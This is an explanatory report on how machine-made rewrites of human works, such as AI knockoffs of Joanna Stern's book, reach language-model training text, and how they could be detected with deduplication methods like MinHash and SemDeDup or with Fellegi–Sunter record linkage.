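# Detecting machine rewrites of human works in language-model training text

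## What machine rewrites are and how they reach training text

A machine rewrite is a text, such as a reworded news article or a summary of a book, that a language model has made from an identifiable human work. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a huge collection of existing text. People now publish machine rewrites on websites and in online bookshops, and developers of new language models gather training text from the web and from books. Tracing a rewrite means finding its source work, the human text it came from. Deciding whether a machine wrote a text is a separate task, and answering one question does not necessarily answer the other.

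In May 2026 the technology journalist Joanna Stern found ten imitations of her new book on Apple Books, days after it went on sale. The book, *I Am Not a Robot*, describes a year in which she used AI tools for almost everything. Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026) quotes Stern's account of the imitations, which included *Joanna Stern On I Am Not A Robot* by "Sophie Mercer" and others credited to "Finn Tech" and "Joana Stern", with one n. Most cost $9.99. Stern bought a few, and the Mercer book was "essentially an AI-generated summary", with chapters and a structure close to the original's, according to 9to5Mac's *AI fakes a growing problem on Apple Books* (2026). Apple removed the imitations after Stern complained, but within about a month at least three new ones were on sale. Mendes's *AI-generated knockoffs of Joanna Stern's book keep appearing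 on Apple Books* reports that Stern also bought two workbooks based on the book from Amazon.

A shopper can immediately connect the Mercer book to Stern's because the title names the source. Without the cover and title page, the connection would be harder to make, because the only clues left would be the order of the chapters, the claims in them, and any names and phrases the model kept.

### Kinds of derivative text

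A derivative text is any text made from an identifiable source work, by a person or a machine. Such texts were common long before language models. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because outlets had run the same agency story, shared an owner or bought the same syndicated piece. Those copies were lightly edited, but language models made thorough rewording easy too. It takes five main forms, which the table applies to one invented sentence: "The Arden mill burned down on 3 March 1911, and forty weavers lost their looms."

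| Kind | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | New wording, same content, similar length | "Fire destroyed Arden's mill in early March 1911 and left forty weavers without looms." |
| Summary | Most of the detail goes | "Arden's mill burned in 1911." |
| Expansion | The model adds material that the source lacks | "Few days shook Arden like 3 March 1911. Flames took the mill, the heart of the town, and forty weavers lost the looms that fed their families." |
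| Merger | Content from several sources runs together | "Arden lost its mill to fire in 1911, two years after the mill at Colne shut." |
| Translation | The language changes | "L'usine d'Arden brûla le 3 mars 1911, et quarante tisserands perdirent leurs métiers." |

Even the paraphrase loses a detail by changing "3 March" to "early March". Real paraphrases lose details too. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared rewrites of the same news-agency text and found that the AI versions dropped more than twice as many of its named people, places and organisations as the journalists' versions did. Expansion makes a text harder to trace for the opposite reason, because it adds details. The heart of the town and the hungry families are not in the source, so searching for them won't find it.

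Published examples rarely fit just one kind of rewrite. The workbooks that Lyz Lenz describes in *AI stole my book and sold it online* are fairly pure summaries. They reduced a 249-page book to bullet points and paragraphs and removed its quotations and citations. Daring Fireball reports that the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill found a 90-page biography of herself on Amazon. It mixed widely available facts with remarks that could apply to anyone, which makes it a merger padded by expansion. It probably has no source work in any useful sense, because no single text supplied much of it.

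At the other extreme, a rewrite barely changes the original. Kendzior (2026) writes that an AI-generated "biography" of her is her own book, nearly word for word, under an invented author's name. Such a book is a near-duplicate, a text that shares most of its wording with another. One text can also contain both near-copied and reworded passages. The Journal's *In this new AI-generated world, everything is kind of plagiarism* reports that readers noticed whole passages in a *New York Times* book review that were almost identical to an earlier *Guardian* review; the freelance reviewer admitted using AI.

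Some imitations come out before the book they imitate, so they cannot derive from its published edition. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, describes a colouring book of literary cats that came out on 11 February, six days after an AI knockoff with almost the same title. The imitator probably worked from the advance listing. It would be correct to link the two books, but a search for shared content might find nothing.

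Derivative works can be legitimate. People have long sold summaries and study guides, and the Amazon rule that Friedman quotes requires the copyright holder's written permission for companion books published outside the United States. AI seems to have sped up the production of such books. NPR's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024) describes an author who looked up her new book on Amazon the day after its release and found a summary of it listed directly below.

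### From web page and book to training text

A language model is first trained to predict words in a large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has scanned the public web since 2008. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures in the 71 scans from January 2019 to August 2026, or about 2.7 billion per scan. Only 58% of the captures yielded at least 500 characters of main text. The rest were mostly menus, login screens and similar content.

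Developers process the raw archive before training on it. They extract the main text of each page, discard pages they judge to be of poor quality, and usually delete near-identical copies. This last step is likely to remove a reprinted news story but much less likely to remove a paraphrase of it, which repeats little of the wording.

Books reach training text by other routes, which developers seldom document in full. Authors have sued OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI for allegedly training on their books, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*. A web crawler cannot normally read an ebook that a shop sells for $9.99, so the Mercer book may never have reached any corpus. The number of similar books that have reached one is unknown. Crawlers can read free web pages that reword articles, and these pages probably supply more of the machine rewrites in training text than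 books do.

### Embeddings, precision and recall, and calibration

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the sentence about the Arden mill becomes (0.9, 0.1), its paraphrase (0.8, 0.2) and a sentence about mortgage rates (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows from the same point. It is 0.99 for the mill sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.22 for the mill sentence and the mortgage sentence. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. They can match a paraphrase to its source even when the two share almost no words, but they also place texts close together that merely cover the same subject. Metales and colleagues found that, according to embedding models, independent reports of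 an event were nearly as similar to the original article as rewrites of it were.

Precision is the share of reported matches that are true, and recall is the share of true matches that a method reports. In their news study, Metales and colleagues used a program to link articles that shared many runs of five words. They labelled 150 linked pairs with an AI assistant's help and found real copying in 123, a precision of 82%. The other 27 were linked because of shared boilerplate, such as login pages. Deleting lines that recurred across many articles raised precision to 97% but lowered recall, because it also removed seven of the true links.

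To measure recall, the researchers needed copies whose origin they knew, so they edited 200 articles the way a client newspaper trims agency copy, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these edited reprints to their originals. They then had a language model, phi4, reword the same 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of these rewrites to their originals. A single recall figure for "copies" would have hidden that difference, so recall means little unless one knows what kind of derivative text the test contained.

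Calibration is how closely a trained model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, it is well calibrated when about 80 are correct and overconfident when only 60 are. Rewrites in the training text could plausibly make calibration worse, because ten reworded versions of one book look like ten books, and a single mistake in the original then appears ten times.

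### How much web text machines write

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored the text with Open Pangram, a detector whose scores run from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more. They flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%.

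The 35% figure is based on a small share of the pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a publication date in their code. At most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages from July 2026 could have counted towards it, and the Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that dated pages are not a random subset of the web. Missing dates also make tracing harder, because when two undated pages have the same content, nothing on either page establishes which came first.

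Pages from 2021 give a baseline for false alarms, because hardly anyone was publishing machine-written prose then. In the first half of that year the detector flagged 1.09% of .com pages, 0.83% of .org pages, 0.57% of .edu pages and 0.41% of .gov pages. If about 1% of human pages trigger a false alarm, roughly one in eleven of the flags in July 2026 is wrong. Detectors also miss some machine text, and a standard correction handles both errors:

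true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector flags 10% of texts and has a 1% false-alarm rate, the true share of machine text is about 9% if the detector catches all of it and about 13% if it catches 70%.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated the share of *new* websites written by machines. They sampled sites from the Internet Archive in 33 monthly batches from August 2022 to May 2025, took the earliest archived version of each page, and ran its longest paragraph through a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025 the detector classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This matches Pew's 35% partly by coincidence, because Pew's figure comes from a crawl a year later and pools everything dated since late 2022, including the early months when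 machine text was rare. Dolezal and colleagues also compared embeddings and found that the AI-classed sites resembled one another more than other sites did, with an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053. Both averages are low, as expected for random pairs of websites, but the difference matters for tracing because two machine-written texts may be a little alike even when they have no source in common.

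The largest and most recent estimate is much higher than Pew's. Visokay and colleagues ran detectors over a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages. They corrected for misses by language, and for false alarms by language, type of site and length of text. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of English-only pages. Pew used the same archive and one of the same detectors a month earlier, and got 10%.

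Part of the gap must arise because Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up 42% of captures. If Pew's sample had the same mix and the detector flagged none of the short pages, Pew's rate among the longer ones would be about 17%. The correction for missed text and the different sampling presumably account for the rest. The higher figure is probably the better guide to training text, since developers also discard nearly empty pages. However, a corpus weighted towards well-known institutions would contain less machine text, since the estimate is about 6% for .edu and .gov pages and 29.5% for .com pages.

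All of these figures count pages that a machine wrote or edited, not rewrites of identifiable works. They include pages such as a machine-written description of a hair salon, which may have no source work, but could miss a nearly verbatim copy of a human book, like the one Kendzior describes, because a detector might well classify it as human prose. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) reports that a National Bureau of Economic Research study found AI-generated text in about half of the 2025 titles sold on Amazon, but that figure also doesn't show how many were rewrites of identifiable works.

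The closest thing to an estimate of rewriting comes from Turkish news. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise articles that a language model had rewritten or revised, applied it to 300 random articles from each year from 2023 to 2026, and found an average rate of 2.5%. At a rate this low, a modest number of false positives could account for most of the result. The classifier also judged each article without looking for the text it might have come from. So the 24% is a rough upper bound on the share of web pages that contain machine rewrites, and there is no good lower bound.

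### Four approaches

Four existing practices could help produce a better figure, and each would treat the Mercer book differently. Near-duplicate matching would look for runs of words that the book shares with Stern's. Probabilistic record linkage, which statisticians use to decide whether two records concern the same person or thing, would add up weaker clues such as the title, the names mentioned and the chapter order. A library cataloguer would decide whether the book is a version of Stern's work or a separate work that depends on it, and would record the relation. An AI-text detector would score the book's prose without comparing it with Stern's.

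Detection approaches differ in whether the traces they rely on survive rewriting, and in whether they can scale to billions of documents when any document might be the source of any other. Whether detection is worth the effort depends on whether training on rewrites makes models less capable or overconfident.

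## The case for matching the wording

Engineers who build pretraining corpora already search billions of documents for duplicates and delete the extra copies. Most of this deduplication works by finding shared text, which is good evidence of copying. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) points out that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote the same source. The evidence is also easy to check, because anyone can compare the two passages, and rerunning the program with the same settings gives the same matches.

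Developers already run these searches, so if the searches could also find machine rewrites, tracing would take little extra work. Whether they can depends on how much of the source's wording a rewrite keeps and how much a match requires.

### Exact copies

The search that takes the least computation uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never do, so a program can find exact copies by computing one code per document and sorting the codes. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots and cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. More than three-quarters of the raw documents were redundant copies, many of them presumably repeat captures of pages that had not changed.

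Adding a single comma to a document completely changes its hash. Engineers can avoid the most trivial mismatches by removing formatting and lowercasing the text before hashing, but a news story reprinted under a new headline still won't match the original.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

The standard way to find inexact copies dates from 1997, when Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, proposed treating a document as a set of short overlapping runs of text, called shingles. A run can consist of words or characters. The three-word shingles of "The Arden mill burned down" are "the arden mill", "arden mill burned" and "mill burned down". Two documents are alike to the extent that their sets overlap, and the usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which Broder called resemblance:

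J(A, B) = shingles in both A and B ÷ shingles in either A or B

It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The invented sentence from the previous section was "The Arden mill burned down on 3 March 1911, and forty weavers lost their looms", and its paraphrase was "Fire destroyed Arden's mill in early March 1911 and left forty weavers without looms." Without capitals and punctuation, the original has 13 three-word shingles and the paraphrase has 12. They share only "march 1911 and", so there are 24 different shingles in all and the Jaccard similarity is 1/24, or about 0.04. The table compares this paraphrase with a light edit that only changes "forty" to "40".

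| Shingle | Light edit | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Two words | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Three words | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Five characters | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Longer shingles lower both scores, because changing one word changes every shingle that contains it. Edits affect shorter shingles less, but shorter shingles also make unrelated texts look alike. With one-word shingles, word order doesn't matter, and any two reports of mill fires would share much of their vocabulary. Five-character shingles, counting spaces, are a common compromise. They keep the light edit above 0.8 and the paraphrase far below it.

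### MinHash signatures

A long document has thousands of shingles, so storing and comparing them all would take a lot of space and computing time. MinHash, from the same paper by Broder, replaces them with a short list of numbers called a signature.

A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. Among all the shingles in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents keep the same number exactly when the shingle that has it occurs in both. The chance of this is the share of all their shingles that occur in both documents, which is the documents' Jaccard similarity.

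Comparing a single number shows only a match or a mismatch, so the program repeats the procedure with many different hash functions. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) used 112 to deduplicate Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text. If two signatures agree in 90 of the 112 places, the estimated similarity is 90/112, or 0.80. The standard error is √(J(1 − J)/112), which is about 0.04 when the true similarity J is 0.8. A signature's length does not depend on the length of the text.

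### Bands

Comparing two signatures takes little computation, but there are still too many pairs to compare. A collection of 30 million documents contains about 450 trillion pairs, and one of 30 billion contains a million times as many. Locality-sensitive hashing skips most pairs by comparing only documents whose signatures partly match.

Alrashed and Orabona divided each signature of 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight. Two documents became a candidate pair if all eight numbers agreed in at least one band. A program can find such pairs by sorting, without looking at any others. If two documents have Jaccard similarity s, one number agrees with probability s, and a whole band agrees with probability s⁸. All 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the chance of becoming a candidate pair is:

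P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Jaccard similarity | Chance that a given band agrees | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 99.96% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.007% | 0.09% |

The light edit of the mill sentence, with a similarity of 0.81, has a 94% chance of becoming a candidate, while the paraphrase, at 0.24, has about a 1 in 7,500 chance.

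Candidate pairs usually have to pass a second test. Alrashed and Orabona accepted a pair if its signatures gave an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. A pair whose true similarity is exactly 0.8 will fall short of that about half the time, so although the table gives it a 92% chance of becoming a candidate, its chance of being matched is closer to 50%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a language model's later training data, in which the developers calculated the exact similarity of each candidate pair from the full sets of shingles. They required 0.95 for a match between two training samples, but only 0.80 when one sample came from a test of the model's abilities, because missing a leaked test question is worse than losing a little training text.

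Engineers can make the cut-off sharper by using longer signatures. Lee and colleagues used signatures 80 times as long, with 9,000 numbers in 450 bands of 20. By the same formula, this raises the chance that a pair becomes a candidate to 99.5% at similarity 0.8 and lowers it to 0.04% at similarity 0.5.

They can also loosen the cut-off to try to catch paraphrases. Regrouping the 112 numbers into 56 bands of two would give the mill paraphrase a 96% chance of becoming a candidate. But two documents with a similarity of only 0.05, which might share nothing except stock phrases, would then have a 13% chance. Nearly all the pairs in a large corpus are unrelated, so the program would again have to compare a sizeable fraction of them, and telling the paraphrases from the rest would still require another method.

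### Clusters

Once matched pairs have been found, the next step is to choose which documents to delete. The usual method is to link every matched pair and treat each connected group as one cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into the same cluster, even if A and C share little. Long chains of such matches can cause errors. Alrashed and Orabona kept only the first document processed in each cluster, so that another run would keep the same documents.

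Most clusters of near-duplicate documents are small. When Lee and colleagues deduplicated C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, they found 1.8 million clusters that were pairs, but also 280 with more than 5,000 documents each, the largest of which had 250,933. Much of the duplicated text was machine-made, but by methods older than language models. Travel sites, for example, had filled one template with thousands of different airports and dates.

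### Speed and recall on large collections

In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues reported the first run on a large part of the web, using 30 million pages that the AltaVista search engine had collected in April 1996. The run took about ten and a half days of processor time. At a similarity of 50% or more, they found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million pages, about 40% of the collection.

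Measuring how many duplicates banding misses requires making all the comparisons it skips. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3 million Common Crawl documents, comparing every pair of signatures and counting pairs with a similarity of 0.7 or more as duplicates. This took five days, while a standard banding program from IBM took two hours and found 92% of the duplicates.

Banding programs of this kind slow down as a corpus grows, because they must check each new batch of documents against everything already admitted. FOLD, built by Bore and colleagues, instead keeps the admitted documents in a graph that links similar ones. To check a new document, the program follows the links towards its closest matches and examines only a few hundred documents on the way. With 30 million documents in the collection, FOLD found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that IBM's program found, depending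 on the dataset. The figure for Common Crawl was 97%, so if IBM's program still catches 92% of the true duplicates at that size, FOLD catches at least 89%.

FOLD's graph has to stay in memory, which limits its size. FOLD's code was not yet available, so Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, built a similar graph using its published settings. The graph exceeded a memory limit of 900 GiB before reaching 450 million documents. Their system uses bands again and stores them on disk, at 128 bytes per document. It indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the signatures, and their company, Zyphra, has used it on more than 30 billion.

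Size is therefore no obstacle to finding near-duplicates. The recall figures don't apply to rewrites, though, because everyone involved defined a duplicate as a document with similar wording. A program that found every pair above 0.7 would have perfect recall by this definition but still miss the mill paraphrase. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists paraphrases and translations among the copies that can score low, and calls deduplication a "practical but imperfect control".

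### Extracts inside longer texts

Jaccard similarity also fails when one text is much longer than the other, even if the copying is word for word. Suppose an 80,000-word book reprints an 800-word newspaper column in full. The column supplies about 1% of the book's shingles, so the Jaccard similarity is about 0.01, and the pair has essentially no chance of becoming a candidate. Broder proposed a separate measure for such cases, called containment:

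containment of A in B = shingles in both A and B ÷ shingles in A

The containment of the column in the book is 1. Containment would be suited to detecting a machine expansion that added padding around an intact source, or a merger that copied whole paragraphs from several places.

Containment is harder to estimate than resemblance because a signature of fixed length is not enough. The sample of shingles has to grow with the document, for instance by keeping every shingle whose number is divisible by 25. Broder and colleagues kept one ten-word shingle in 25, which would leave about 32 for the newspaper column. Very short extracts leave too few shingles for a reliable estimate.

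Another method skips sampling and finds every long passage that occurs more than once. It relies on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of all the endings of a text. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana", which has six endings, starting at letters 1 to 6. In alphabetical order they are:

| Ending | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
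| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

Sorting puts endings that begin alike next to each other. "Ana" and "anana" are neighbours and both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana", starting at letters 2 and 4. To search a corpus, the program joins all the documents into one text, sorts its endings and reads the list once, noting neighbours that begin with the same long passage. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the corpus.

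Lee and colleagues looked for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They found that such passages made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4.

This is probably the most useful of the wording methods for detecting machine rewrites, since it needs only one surviving passage, whatever the text around it. A long quotation that a language model left unchanged would be enough to link a rewritten chapter to its source, or at least to another text that quotes the same words. But the passage has to survive exactly. Changing one token in every 50 leaves no run long enough to find, even though a reader would easily see that the two texts were the same. The method might miss the book review that repeated passages from the *Guardian* almost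 word for word, depending on where the small changes fell.

### From wording to meaning

Some engineers have extended deduplication to texts that share no wording by comparing embeddings instead of shingles. The best-known method is *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023). *SemDeDup* computes an embedding for each document and uses k-means clustering to sort the embeddings into thousands of groups of near neighbours. Within each group, it calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, treats pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates, and keeps one document from each set of duplicates. Like the bands, the groups allow the program to make far fewer comparisons. They also have a similar drawback, because the program never compares a rewrite with its source if the two land in different groups.

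Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates from semantically redundant texts, which matters for tracing. Semantic duplicates contain largely the same information in a different form, such as two sentences that differ only in their synonyms. Semantically redundant texts overlap in content but do not come from the same original. A strict threshold should yield mostly duplicates, and a looser one also includes redundant texts. In C4, however, the semantic duplicates found at the strict threshold were mainly templates with a few words changed, such as a place name. At looser thresholds, the examples included a group of unrelated advertisements for Nike shoes. The experiment didn't test whether any threshold would pick out paraphrases of a particular work without including other texts on the same subject.

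Li and colleagues found that even in the top range of cosine similarity, from 0.99 to 1, 37.5% of pairs were not true duplicates. Technical documents were especially at risk of false matches because those in the same field share so much terminology. Li and colleagues reduced the error rate to 28% with a points system. Each neighbour in the top range adds eight points to a document's score, and the program deletes the document only if its score passes ten. This protects unusual documents from a single mistaken match, but a book with exactly one machine rewrite would also stay below the threshold, however close the match.

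Embedding-based removal is now an ordinary step in preparing training text. NVIDIA's data-preparation software includes a version of SemDeDup that requires graphics processors. Developers generally run it after MinHash has removed the easy cases. *ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) combined MinHash and SemDeDup on web pages about manufacturing and removed about 80% of them.

### What deduplication is for

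Armingaud and Besançon wanted to save computing time, and they cut their model's training time by a third. Abbas and colleagues had the same aim, and with C4 they matched the performance of a model trained on the full dataset while using 10% to 15% less computation.

The other main purpose of deduplication is to stop models from memorising their training text and repeating it word for word. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after deduplication. Each model then wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the model's output consisted of runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training text. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.19%, and removing repeated passages reduced it to 0.14%.

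Neither purpose requires anyone to know which text came first. A developer who wants to save computing time can delete any copy, so the document that Alrashed and Orabona's rule keeps could easily be a reprint of an original that it deletes. Yang and colleagues' index stores codes for the bands, labelled by dataset so that the company can withdraw a whole dataset if, say, a licence requires it. The index does not record which earlier document a new one matched. Deduplication can also destroy evidence of origin. Lee and colleagues warn that deleting repeated passages may remove credits and attributions, which often recur across documents, and leave the text they belonged to.

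Alrashed and Orabona recorded which datasets contained each document. More than 40% of the tokens in the main Arabic web collections also appeared in another collection. They reasoned that a page several teams had independently chosen to keep was probably good, and the Arabic model they trained on such pages outperformed one trained on the best single collection. However, their labels only identify who collected a copy, not who wrote it.

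The method would need few changes to trace near-copies. Broder and colleagues described themselves in 1997 as "less concerned with plagiarism" than an earlier project, and listed plagiarism detection last among their possible applications, but their system already had most of the necessary functions. It kept a sorted list of sampled shingles and the documents that contained them. A user could submit any text, including one from outside the collection, and usually get back similar documents within a few seconds. Broder and colleagues also suggested combining crawls from different dates to find pages that had moved. A developer who kept both the list and the crawl dates could trace a near-verbatim copy, like the "biography" that Kendzior found, back to the earliest version in the corpus.

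## The case for probabilistic record linkage

The paraphrase of the sentence about the Arden mill shares only one three-word shingle with the original, but both mention Arden, a mill, a fire, March 1911, forty weavers and the loss of their looms. Any one of these details could occur in an unrelated text, but all six are very unlikely to occur together by coincidence.

Probabilistic record linkage calculates how remarkable it would be for two records to agree as much as they do by coincidence. Statisticians developed it for imperfect records, such as birth and marriage registrations, on which no single item is enough to prove a match. The method gives each item a numerical weight and adds up the weights. Applied to machine rewrites, it would not need shared wording. A language model can replace nearly every word of a history of Arden, but if it also replaced the people, dates and numbers,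 the result would hardly be a version of that history.

Weighting the details that two records share works better than counting them. The Statistical Society of Canada points out that counting produces ties, because one record can agree with two others on the same number of items. Two articles that both mention London and 2020 share as many details as two that both mention Arden and forty weavers, but the Arden articles are much more likely to be related.

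### Births and marriages in British Columbia

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959) used a computer to link 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 to 114,471 marriages registered there from 1946 to 1955. They wanted to follow families through official records to study hereditary disease and the effects of low-level radiation. The two files shared no reference number. Both gave the couple's surnames, initials and birthplaces, but there was some discrepancy in about 10% of the true links involving live births and 25% of those involving stillbirths.

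When two records agree on a husband's and wife's birthplaces, that is weak evidence that they describe the same couple if both spouses came from British Columbia, but strong evidence if he came from Switzerland and she came from New Zealand. Newcombe and colleagues expressed such evidence as odds and took logarithms to base 2, so that they could add the logarithms instead of multiplying the odds. Each unit, now usually called a bit, doubles the odds, so ten bits multiply them by about 1,000.

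If a share p of people have a certain birthplace, two records of the same person will both show it with probability about p, and two unrelated records with probability p². The weight of the agreement is therefore log2(p/p²), or −log2 p. This is one bit for a birthplace that half the population shares, and ten bits for one that about one person in 1,000 has.

The program found 98.3% of the true links, and 0.7% of the links it made were false. Extra clues helped even when the main ones were already good. About 0.2% of links were false because the couple's details were not distinctive enough when the records included ages, compared with 1.2% when they did not.

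### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Ten years later two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics gave this procedure a mathematical foundation. In the model that Fellegi and Sunter (1969) set out in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, every clue has two probabilities:

- m is the chance that the clue agrees when the two records are a true match.
- u is the chance that it agrees when they are not.

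*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free linkage program Splink, describes m as mainly a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Two records of the same person might show the same date of birth 98% of the time and differ otherwise because of errors, so m is 0.98. If dates of birth are spread over about 30 years, two different people share one about once in 10,000 times, so u is about 0.0001.

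The match weight is the evidence that a clue gives for a true match, in bits. It depends on whether the clue agrees:

weight if the clue agrees = log2(m/u)

weight if it disagrees = log2((1 − m)/(1 − u))

Agreement on date of birth adds 13.3 bits to the weight for a match, and disagreement subtracts 5.6. For a person's sex, m might also be 0.98, but u is about 0.5, so agreement adds only 1 bit while disagreement subtracts 4.6. A clue can therefore be nearly useless for confirming a match but good for ruling one out. An item missing from either record has a weight of zero.

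Fellegi and Sunter add up the weights and compare the total with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, and pairs below the lower one are non-links. Pairs in between are possible links, which a person has to examine in a step called clerical review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review for any chosen rates of false links and missed links.

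For some pairs, even a reviewer can only estimate the probability of a match. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reproduces three records from testimony about the civil war in El Salvador. All three name a José Flores who died in the same municipality in 1981, but one gives the month of his death as January, one as February and one as March. The records could describe one man, two or three.

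To turn a total weight into a probability, one also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds of a match before looking at any clues. On the logarithmic scale these are just another number to add:

M = log2(prior odds) + sum of the match weights

probability of a match = 2^M ÷ (1 + 2^M)

In an example from Splink's guide, two records disagree on date of birth and city but agree on forename, surname and email address. The agreements outweigh the disagreements, so the probability of a match is 99.9%.

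The thresholds should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Binette and Steorts describe a 1968 proposal by Tepping to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected loss. If wrongly calling a book a rewrite is 20 times as bad as missing a rewrite, and nobody can review the case, it makes sense to report a link only if its probability is above 20/21, or about 95%.

### Turning a text into a record

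The mathematics doesn't require the records to be about people. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) says that the program makes no assumptions about what it links and has also been used for companies. But a chapter of a book lacks the fields that a record has, such as a surname and a date of birth.

Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested Splink and a similar program, fastLink, on several kinds of data. Both programs linked nearly every voter correctly in clean voter records, but they found almost none of the matches between whole paragraphs. The paragraph tests involved linking summaries of US congressional bills to the bills, and Wikipedia articles in six languages to their English counterparts. Both programs compared each paragraph with the others as a single string of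 characters, and by that measure nearly every pair was equally different.

So the text has to become a record first. A program could extract these fields:

- **Names.** These are the less common people, places and organisations in the text. Agreement might mean that the longer text contains at least half of the shorter one's names.
- **Uncommon figures.** Forty weavers would count, but round numbers and recent years would not.
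- **Order of topics.** This is the sequence in which the text takes up its subjects, such as the order of a book's chapters.
- **Title.** A knockoff often needs to resemble the original's title to attract buyers.

The publication date works differently, because a rewrite's date should only be later than its source's, not match it. The date is therefore more useful for ruling out a direction of copying than for finding the pair.

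Fellegi and Sunter allowed a comparison to have any number of outcomes, not just yes or no. One outcome could be agreement on a particular value, such as a name, and they showed that agreement on a rarer name has more weight. A match on the name of an obscure Arden weaver could therefore count for more than a match on Apple.

The values in this table are invented, and the weights follow from the two formulas above.

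| Clue | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Uncommon figures | 0.6 | 0.0005 | +10.2 | −1.3 |
| Order of topics | 0.5 | 0.01 | +5.6 | −1.0 |
| Title | 0.7 | 0.002 | +8.5 | −1.7 |

Suppose a collection of ten million texts contains the one source of a suspected rewrite. The prior odds that any given text is the source are about one in ten million, or −23.3 bits. If all four clues agree, they add 34.1 bits. The total is +10.9 bits, or odds of about 1,900 to 1 that this text is the source.

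| Clues that agree | Sum of weights | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 34.1 | 99.95% |
| All except order of topics | 27.5 | 95% |
| All except title | 24.0 | 62% |
| All except figures | 22.6 | 39% |
| All except names | 21.0 | 17% |
| Names and figures only | 17.3 | 1.6% |

If the names differ, the total falls by 13.1 bits, because the pair loses the 9.8 bits for agreement and also takes the penalty of 3.3. If the developer linked pairs above 99% probability and rejected those below 1%, only full agreement would produce an automatic link, and a person would have to review all the other cases in the table. A missing title lowers the probability less than a different one does. If the other three clues agreed, the probability would be 84% if someone had stripped the title page from the suspected rewrite, compared with 62% if the title were different.

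The right value of m depends on the kind of rewrite. A translation should keep nearly all the names, but a short summary might lose most of them. In the study of news-agency text described earlier, AI versions dropped more names than journalists' versions did. If rewrites often lose names, a disagreement on names is weaker evidence against a match. Lowering m for names from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the 17% in the table to 51%, so it would make sense to estimate m separately for summaries, paraphrases and translations.

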